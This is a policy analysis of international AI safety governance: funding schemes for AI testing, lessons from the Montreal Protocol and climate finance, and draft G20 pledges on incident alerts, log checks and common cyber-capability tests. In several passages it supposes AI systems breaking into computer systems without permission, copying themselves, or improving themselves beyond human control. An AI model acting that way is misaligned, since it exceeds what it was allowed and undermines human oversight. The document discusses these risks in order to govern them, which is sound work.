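A fund would probably win more support if the countries receiving the money also helped decide how to spend it. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

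### Computing, testing and research

The largest pledges are for access to computing and skills. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed a fund, starting with $1–3 billion, to bring the least prepared countries up to a basic level of skills, computing, data and models over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Secretary-General Guterres asked for the full $3 billion in New Delhi, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). But in July 2026 the president of the General Assembly said the UN would not set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures, Donmez reported. By 4 December the fund did not appear to exist.

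Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit, announced $400 million in funding in *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The funders include the French government, Google, Salesforce and several charitable foundations. Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), so the announced funding was 16% of its goal. Neither figure shows how much the funders have paid.

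Other schemes for access have multiplied since:

- The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI in Africa at the Johannesburg G20 in November 2025. A year later, an official said that just over 10% was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026).
- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme aim to "coordinate" $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries (iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). Coordinating is a weaker promise than paying, because the total can include money that others would have invested anyway.
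- The World Bank announced in October 2026 that countries, at first in Africa and Latin America, would be able to share AI chips and pay only for what they use (Down To Earth's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* (2026)).

Governments have promised far less for testing in other countries, and have mostly funded their own institutes. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million in 2025. The closest thing to international support is South Korea's $20 million fund at the Asian Development Bank, agreed in November 2026 (WAM, *ADB, Republic of Korea establish $20 million fund to expand AI*, 2026). The fund will pay for assessments of whether countries can identify and manage AI risks, but it must also cover work on schools, hospitals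 and farms.

Safety research depends mainly on national programmes. Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, began with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others contributed, and had chosen its first 60 projects. Guterres wants about 80 times that amount for access to AI. No agreement between governments obliges any of them to fund safety research. Because everyone can use published results, each government has some reason to let the others pay.

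Funding access to computing power probably gives poorer states the strongest reason to sign a text, but funding tests is most closely tied to a rule. A government that receives computing power can ignore the rule and still use the computers. Funders can much more easily withhold payment for an agreed test if the test never happens.

### Two earlier promises of money

The Montreal Protocol's members created its Multilateral Fund in 1990, when China and India were still outside the protocol. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and offered up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

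The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the protocol, which are the extra expenses the rules cause. If a refrigerator factory has to replace machinery to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for a larger factory. Members adopted a list of the kinds of cost that qualify. The protocol also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this help, so rich members could hardly demand compliance while withholding the money.

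At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year the total passed the target. Oxfam put the real value of the 2020 support at $21–24.5 billion, mainly because most of it was loans, which Oxfam counted at much less than face value. The Copenhagen text could not settle the argument because it allowed "a wide variety of sources, public and private" and did not specify how to count a loan.

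| Drafting choice | Multilateral Fund | Climate promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each developed member, in shares based on the UN's scale of contributions | Developed countries "jointly" |
| What counts | Contributions to one fund, which pays for agreed types of cost | Public and private money through many channels |
| By when | A new budget every three years | A yearly total, 11 years ahead |
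| Who controls the money | A committee with equal seats for developed and developing countries | No single body |
| Outcome | Most contributions paid, with some arrears | Two years late, and disputed |

The pledge's biggest weakness was probably the word "jointly". No government had promised a specific amount, so when the total fell short in 2020, no particular government had broken its promise. Under the Multilateral Fund, anyone can see which countries are behind on their contributions, as several former Soviet states have been.

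Drafting explains only part of the difference. The climate target was more than 1,000 times the ozone fund's first annual budget and was meant to help change whole economies, while the ozone fund dealt with a short list of chemicals and a limited number of factories. Shared testing of AI models is more like the ozone fund, because an institute can list the staff and computing a test requires, whereas "closing the AI divide" is closer to the climate promise.

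### Splitting a testing budget

Suppose the G20 agreed to spend $100 million a year on shared testing. That would fund a dozen institutes at the rate Canada set in 2024, roughly US$7 million a year each, and leave some money for joint exercises.

The UN divides its own budget among its members using a published scale. Rates depend mainly on national income, with reductions for poorer and heavily indebted countries, and no country pays more than 22%. On the scale for 2025–2027, the G20's 19 countries together pay about 81.2%. Dividing each country's rate by that total gives its share of the testing budget, so the United States would pay 22 ÷ 81.2, or 27.1%. The example leaves out the European Union and the African Union, which are also G20 members but have no rate on the scale.

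| Country | UN rate, % | All 19 pay, $ million | Without the US | Without the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00 | 27.1 | – | – |
| China | 20.00 | 24.6 | 33.8 | – |
| Japan | 6.93 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Germany | 5.69 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.99 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| Brazil | 1.41 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| India | 1.11 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Other 12 countries | 20.07 | 24.7 | 33.9 | 51.2 |

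These sums are all small relative to a national budget. Britain would pay about $10 million a year even if the two largest contributors did not join. A coalition could therefore afford shared testing without them, although it would still need access to their companies' models.

Countries may find it harder to agree on who should pay at all. The Multilateral Fund treats China as a developing country, so China receives money from it. An AI fund that copied this rule would excuse one of the two leading AI powers from contributing, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that. China might answer that the United States should pay more than a share based on its national income, because it has the richest AI companies.

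Companies could pay instead. The United Nations report suggests that large technology platforms voluntarily donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Companies could also stop donating whenever profits fell or they disliked a test result.

### A pledge that someone could check

A text for the testing fund might read:

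> From 2028 to 2030, each participating government will pay its share of $100 million a year into a fund for testing frontier models. Shares will follow the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted to add up to 100%. Payment is due in cash by 31 March each year. The fund will pay the agreed extra costs of national AI safety institutes that run the common tests, half in advance and half once the institute has given its results to the other participants. A committee will approve all spending and publish every payment. Countries that receive money will hold half the committee's seats. A government more than six months late with its payment will lose its vote until it pays.

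The draft passes all five parts of the test. Requiring cash avoids arguments about the value of donated computing time, which a company could price as it liked. The advance matters because an institute needs money to hire the people whose work would earn the second payment.

The penalty is mild, and a new government could still cancel the contribution. The UN report describes a stronger method. Donors to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, made pledges lasting 10–20 years. Because these pledges were legally binding, unlike a promise in a summit communiqué, investors were willing to buy World Bank bonds backed by them. The bond sales nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

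Voluntary funds are vulnerable to donors becoming less willing to give, including the fund that the UN report recommends as a model. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, yet all but one of its ten leading donors reduced their latest pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). Newer funds are smaller. One session at a UN biodiversity conference in October 2026 raised $60 million for a fund that had collected $446 million in commitments in about three years (allAfrica's *Global Biodiversity Fund Receives $60 Million in New Pledges*). By that standard, $100 million a year for testing looks realistic, but $3 billion for access looks very ambitious.

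### Duplication, empty signatures and suppliers

Critics can fairly object that another fund would duplicate existing aid. The UN report warns of competition between funds and duplicated administration, and several of the schemes for computing and skills appeared after it was published. It also found that recent announcements might miss 48 vulnerable states outside Africa, though the newer Asian and Latin American schemes may fill some of that gap. The objection is weak for testing because there is little aid to duplicate. A government could still rename old aid as a new contribution, and a promise of "additional" money prevents this only if the text names a baseline year.

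A fund might also pay governments that sign a pledge but don't change what they do. Paying for results reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end its production of CFCs. From about 2013, scientists measured new emissions of one of these chemicals, and they could trace much of the increase to eastern China because the gas reached their instruments abroad. An AI fund could not rely on this kind of detection, so it should pay for acts that leave evidence, such as a completed test with its logs, and not for a general promise to govern AI well. But if the conditions were very strict, the countries with the fewest trained staff would be the most likely to miss their targets and lose the money.

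The Emirati initiative shows how a fund can subsidise suppliers. An export office manages the financing, and it can support Emirati companies by lending to foreign governments that buy their products. An African country may get a useful data centre this way, but the loan money goes back to Emirati industry and the country still has to repay it. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI* argues that any new UN mechanism must prevent conflicts of interest.

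The conflict would be worse in testing, because an institute that relied on free computing from a developer might hesitate to publish a bad result about that developer's model. Governments could accept company money on the condition that donors have no say in which models the institutes test, and could require open bidding for equipment. Open bidding would help less with AI chips, because so few firms make the most advanced ones that much of the money would reach the same suppliers whoever won the contract.

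## What could a single meeting realistically secure?

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in mid-December 2026, and it wants the group's leaders to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI safety on 27–28 November 2027. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which reports a Politico analysis. British officials can therefore still choose which promises to put in it.

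### The Manchester Compact

10 Downing Street published Prime Minister Burnham's four safeguards on 30 November. None of them is a rule yet, but two could become rules with a few more details.

| Burnham's safeguard | What it leaves open | A rule that would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Who must be able to stop which systems, and how fast | Regular checks of AI systems' activity logs |
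| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Which incidents, to whom, within how many hours | A reporting deadline and a named authority |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who appoints the experts and what they may see | A common test with guaranteed access |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Nearly everything | None that covers it all |

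Burnham and his team were still working on the safeguards the weekend before he presented them to MPs, enikos.gr reports. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said they needed much more work. An unnamed Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. These criticisms are fair, but a vague plan does little harm in December 2026. It would do much more in March 2027, when the leaders' negotiators, or sherpas, usually settle what a summit will attempt.

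The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs both the United States and China to agree to any compact in the group's name. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government should build something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another source thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The term "coalition of the willing" recalls the countries that offered to help secure Ukraine after the war. Politico noted that those countries have spent almost two years working on security arrangements that do not yet exist.

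Britain could also lose some goodwill with its closest ally, the United States, by leading a coalition. In September, the Armenian site mitk.am reported that Burnham's government feared alienating the White House by signing formal agreements at that stage. In the same article, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who represents Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the European Union would push Britain out of its coordinating role if they could. Britain may therefore lose that role if it waits.

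In early September, by contrast, ministers from all G20 members backed the Carolina Principles, American guidelines that discourage new AI regulators. G20 leaders are due to adopt them in Miami, according to Business Standard. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said that countries supporting the principles had agreed not to write entirely new regulations for AI and to concentrate on "novel" situations, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

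This doesn't rule out a compact. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign health system without anyone telling it to is surely a novel situation, and an existing cyber authority could receive the report. The ministers also made AI standards one of the six pillars of their declaration, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). British negotiators could present a common test as work on that pillar. A new international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with the principles.

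Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until his own deadline, the November 2027 summit, to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His main evidence was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the institute wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models and that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute is highly uncertain but believes that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham also said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

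If he is right, governments should start whatever they can before Manchester and use the summit to adopt it formally. For example, they can exchange contact points for incidents without involving their leaders.

### Meetings before the summit

| Date | Meeting | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 leaders in Miami | Private talks about the four safeguards |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | First sherpa meeting | An outline of the compact |
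| March 2027 | Second sherpa meeting | A decision on what leaders will try to agree |
| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue in New York | Comments from countries outside the G20 |
| 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Promises by companies; work on risk thresholds |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders in Manchester | Adoption |

The Miami summit will probably contribute little in public. According to enikos.gr, officials expect no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will dominate the summit because Trump has invited Russia. Jonathan Black, the former British sherpa, expects something at a very high level, such as a speech by Burnham. The first version of the compact therefore has to reach other governments in the winter, which would leave about eight months between the March meeting and the summit to settle the remaining disputes.

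### What leaders can settle in two days

Leaders can adopt a text that their officials have nearly finished, and they can resolve the last few disputes because nobody at home outranks them. They can also promise money, name the authority that will respond to alerts from other countries, set a deadline and give an existing body a new job. The 2009 London summit did most of this.

Leaders cannot write technical standards at a single meeting. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at Britain's AI Security Institute until August 2026, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. Some people in the British government therefore favour two stages. The first would be standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist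 it. Leaders can help with the first stage by telling their AI institutes to publish a test by a certain date and letting them choose the questions.

A summit cannot ratify a treaty on behalf of a parliament. It also cannot create an inspectorate in a weekend, because inspectors need training, equipment and a legal right to enter buildings. Presidents and prime ministers usually cannot order a private company to hand over its logs without a law that allows it. A good summit text gives legislatures time to pass such a law and includes something governments can do in the meantime.

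### Five kinds of pledge, ranked

The ranking below is this reference's own judgement, not a published one. Each kind of pledge gets one to three points on three questions:

- **Text:** three points if governments or regulators already use similar wording, two if parts of it exist, and one if there are only proposals.
- **Checking:** three points if outsiders can easily see a breach, two if they can often see one, and one if they would need the developer's cooperation.
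- **Signatories:** three points if both leading powers and many others might join, two if a substantial group might, and one if very few would.

| Pledge | Text | Checking | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Funding for shared tests | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Joint testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Data-centre declarations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Limits on training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

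Incident reporting ranks first because European and American laws already contain usable wording, and because the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for alerts. It loses a point on verification because a victim may never notice an intrusion that a company keeps secret.

Funding is the easiest pledge to check, since a payment either arrives or doesn't. But the US administration is unlikely to pay its share, because it spends far less on its own testing. That share of a $100 million fund would be about $27 million a year if all 19 G20 countries paid. According to an Associated Press report on WPXI, the American testing institute receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

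Joint testing can build on the institutes' existing network, but China does not belong to it. Declarations of large data centres would be fairly easy to check, but governments have not negotiated a text and military sites would be a problem. A limit on training comes last because inspectors could not reliably enforce it against a determined state, and neither leading power wants one.

Different weights change the order very little. Reporting and funding tie if checking counts double, or if reporting gets only one point for checking, which a sceptic could reasonably argue for. Declarations and training limits stay at the bottom in both cases.

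### A one-page pledge

The following draft combines the three highest-ranked kinds of pledge. Its dates assume that leaders adopt it in Manchester.

> 1. This is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. "Developers" are companies in a participating country that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
>
> 2. By 31 January 2028, each participating government will publish a contact point for AI incidents that answers at all hours. From then on, a government that learns that a developer's AI system has entered a computer system in another participating country without permission will alert that country's contact point within 24 hours. The receiving government will use the alert only to respond to the incident.
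>
> 3. By 1 January 2029, each government will require its developers to check their AI systems' activity logs at least every 30 days. A developer with good reason to suspect that its AI system has entered a computer system without permission will tell the government within 72 hours.
>
> 4. By 30 June each year, starting in 2028, the participating AI safety institutes will choose a common test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. By 30 November, they will run it on each developer's most capable released model and publish the model's name, the date and the score. They will also name any developer that refuses them access.
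>
> 5. From 2028 to 2030, governments will pay a total of $100 million in cash into a fund for these tests by 31 March each year. The annex lists each government's share. Countries that receive money will hold half the seats on the fund's committee.
>
> 6. By 31 January each year, starting in 2029, each government will publish the dates of its alerts, tests and payments. By 31 March, a panel of three institutes will list every missed deadline. A government that still hasn't met a missed commitment by 30 June will lose its vote on the fund and its access to other institutes' unpublished results until it does.
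>
> 7. By 30 November 2029, governments will meet to revise the number of operations in clause 1, the incidents covered and the test. At that meeting they will either adopt a rule on declaring large data centres or each publish its reasons for refusing.

The draft passes all five parts of the test used throughout this reference. It specifies who acts, what they do and by when. Outsiders can measure the result using the published dates and scores, and clause 6 sets a penalty for missed deadlines.

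Clause 2 starts nine weeks after the summit, since governments can pass on what they already know. Making companies report under clause 3 may take a new law, so legislatures get 13 months. In Britain, the cyber security bill now before Parliament would not be enough, because it makes essential services report attacks on themselves but does not require AI developers to report intrusions carried out by their own systems.

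Testing only released models is a concession that spares developers the delay and loss of secrecy that testing before launch would cause, so the American government would have less reason to object. But the public would learn that a model is good at hacking only after anyone could use it. Countries without an institute would also depend on others to run the tests, though Burnham has offered to share the British institute's expertise, which could help.

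The draft also does very little about the danger that worries Burnham most, an AI system that improves itself without human help. A company could build one and comply with every clause, as long as the system never broke into anyone's computer. Governments could address this at the review, for instance by requiring developers to tell their national institute when AI systems take over most of the work of building the next model. They would first have to agree on how to measure the share of work done by AI, and no common method is ready.

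### Three groups of signatories

The pledge would have to change with its signatories. The table compares three versions.

| Part of the pledge | Whole G20 | Coalition without Washington or Beijing | United States and China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those based in a member country | Those that offer models in a participating country | Those based in either country |
| Alerts | Within 24 hours, through existing authorities | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
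| Reports by companies | "In line with national law" | Within 72 hours | Left to each country |
| Testing | Voluntary; members publish who took part | Common test of models on sale | Exchange of methods |
| Money | Voluntary | Fixed shares | None |
| Follow-up | Published dates, no penalty | Published dates and penalty | Published trials of the line |
| Parts passed | First four, for alerts | All five | First four, for alerts |

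In the G20 version, any government could remove a clause by refusing to accept it. The penalty would probably go first, followed by the fixed shares and the 72-hour deadline. Russia is a member, and many other members may not want to tell Moscow that an intruder has found a way into one of their computer systems, so the alert would have to stay very short. Even this reduced version would improve on the earlier summit texts, because a government that named no contact point by the end of January 2028 would visibly have broken its promise.

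A coalition could keep the complete text, but few frontier developers are based in its likely members. It would have to apply the duties to any company that offers a frontier model in its members' markets, as Australia plans to do with independent evaluation. Companies would then have to choose between complying and losing those customers. A group that included the European Union, Canada, Britain and Australia might be too large a market for a developer to leave, while Australia alone might not be. The American government could still make this difficult. It has reportedly held up British testers' access to new models, and it might treat the coalition's rules as an attack on American companies.

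Part of such a coalition already exists. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, though news reports often mention 22 countries. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

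The leaders who signed the Call include those of at least five of the G20's 19 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), along with the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain did not sign. Britain's absence would make it awkward for Burnham to ask these leaders to join a coalition of his own. But Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has given him an opening by expressing hope that the G7 and the British G20 presidency will take up the subject, because both are more focused than the United Nations, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

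On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). A coalition could add deadlines and named authorities to both promises.

For the United States and China alone, a few sentences would do:

> By 31 January 2027, each government will publish a contact point for AI incidents. Each will alert the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed in its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission. They will test these contact points every three months and publish the date of each test.

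This version includes no funding, panel or common test, and it imposes no requirements on either country's models. The two presidents could adopt it when they meet in Miami, without waiting for Manchester. Other countries would get no alerts under it, but their governments could copy the wording.

### Red lines, a treaty and a slower pace

Several groups want much more than this. During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced bans on certain AI uses and behaviors. As of 4 December 2026, governments have no such agreement, and the G20 meeting in Miami is very unlikely to produce one.

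Red lines could still be a good idea even if the date were missed. The United States and China have already accepted one clear line, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A line against AI systems copying themselves without permission could be written just as clearly, but outsiders could seldom see a company cross it in its own data centre. Enforcing red lines would therefore require the reporting and testing clauses, or something like them.

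Treaty proposals differ widely. The draft by Scher and colleagues to halt the development of AI beyond human ability is far more precise than any summit text, and a meeting could in principle adopt it. But its cap on training is a hundredth of the figure in the one-page pledge, so enforcing it would require inspectors who can find very small sites. It would also require two great powers to give up the technology they are competing over. Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, proposed something milder in a letter in September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that he asked for a new multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he said would not be a ban on innovation. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability, which is not how the American administration uses the word. His letter could start a negotiation,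 but it leaves nearly everything for the negotiators to decide.

The 2026 calls to pace frontier development came mainly from inside the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the best-known one in September. According to IBTimes UK, his second essay, in November, proposed principles for legislation that combine risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators with measures to manage the speed of development. A modest summit text could begin most of these, but not managing the pace, because someone would have to decide which companies slow down, by how much and for how long. The obvious measure of pace is the compute used in training, which leads back to the lowest-ranked pledge. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call did not ask developers to slow down.

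Supporters of these plans can fairly reply that the ranking measures what governments would accept today, not how much protection each pledge offers. Ranking the pledges by protection could almost reverse the order. If the British institute's worst fears came true, an alert within 24 hours would help little, while a limit on training might have prevented the problem. But a limit would not prevent it if neither leading power signed and nobody could check compliance.

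### Whether small pledges lead to stronger rules

People who favour small steps expect each one to make the next easier. Officials who have exchanged a few alerts know each other and have some evidence about which incidents matter. Institutes that have run the same test together can spot a false result faster. In Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks with no penalty for breaking the promise, and within two years several places had made such frameworks a legal duty.

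Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, finds a similar pattern in the G20 itself. His group analysed 71 official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found that none discussed AI governance in terms of a race or rivalry. Each presidency built on the previous ones. Japan's introduced non-binding AI principles in 2019, and Italy's added accountability and transparency standards in 2021. Turobov thinks the G20 deliberately kept cooperation on AI separate from its members' other disputes, even during a pandemic and a war.

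His documents show that governments can keep talking, which has some value. But they are weak evidence that small steps add up to rules, because he studied their wording, not what governments did about them. Eight years of additions gave no G20 member a duty that another could check. The next major addition, the Carolina Principles, discourages new regulators and could make stronger rules harder to write. A series of small steps can evidently change direction when the host changes.

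Critics also fear that a modest pledge will replace a stronger one. Leaders who sign a compact can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite their compliance when a legislature proposes something stricter. The first stage of the British plan carries this risk, since companies would oversee the standards themselves and may want to keep it that way. Governments agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 and took another 33 years to agree to a complete one. They may not have that long with AI if it is advancing as fast as Burnham believes.

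The critics have a weaker case for their alternative. Nobody has shown that governments would have adopted red lines or a training limit if they had refused to discuss anything smaller. The campaign for red lines set a firm deadline and gathered famous supporters, but governments are about to miss that deadline.

The Montreal Protocol also began modestly, but unlike the test ban it required regular reviews, and its members soon tightened it. Two old agreements can't prove that the reviews explain the different outcomes, and replacing spray cans was much easier than giving up weapons tests. Still, the comparison suggests writing the next decision into the first text, so clause 7 of the draft requires governments either to declare their data centres or to publish their reasons for refusing. If most of them refuse in November 2029, and their reasons are no better than they are now, critics will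 have a strong case that the small pledge replaced a larger one.
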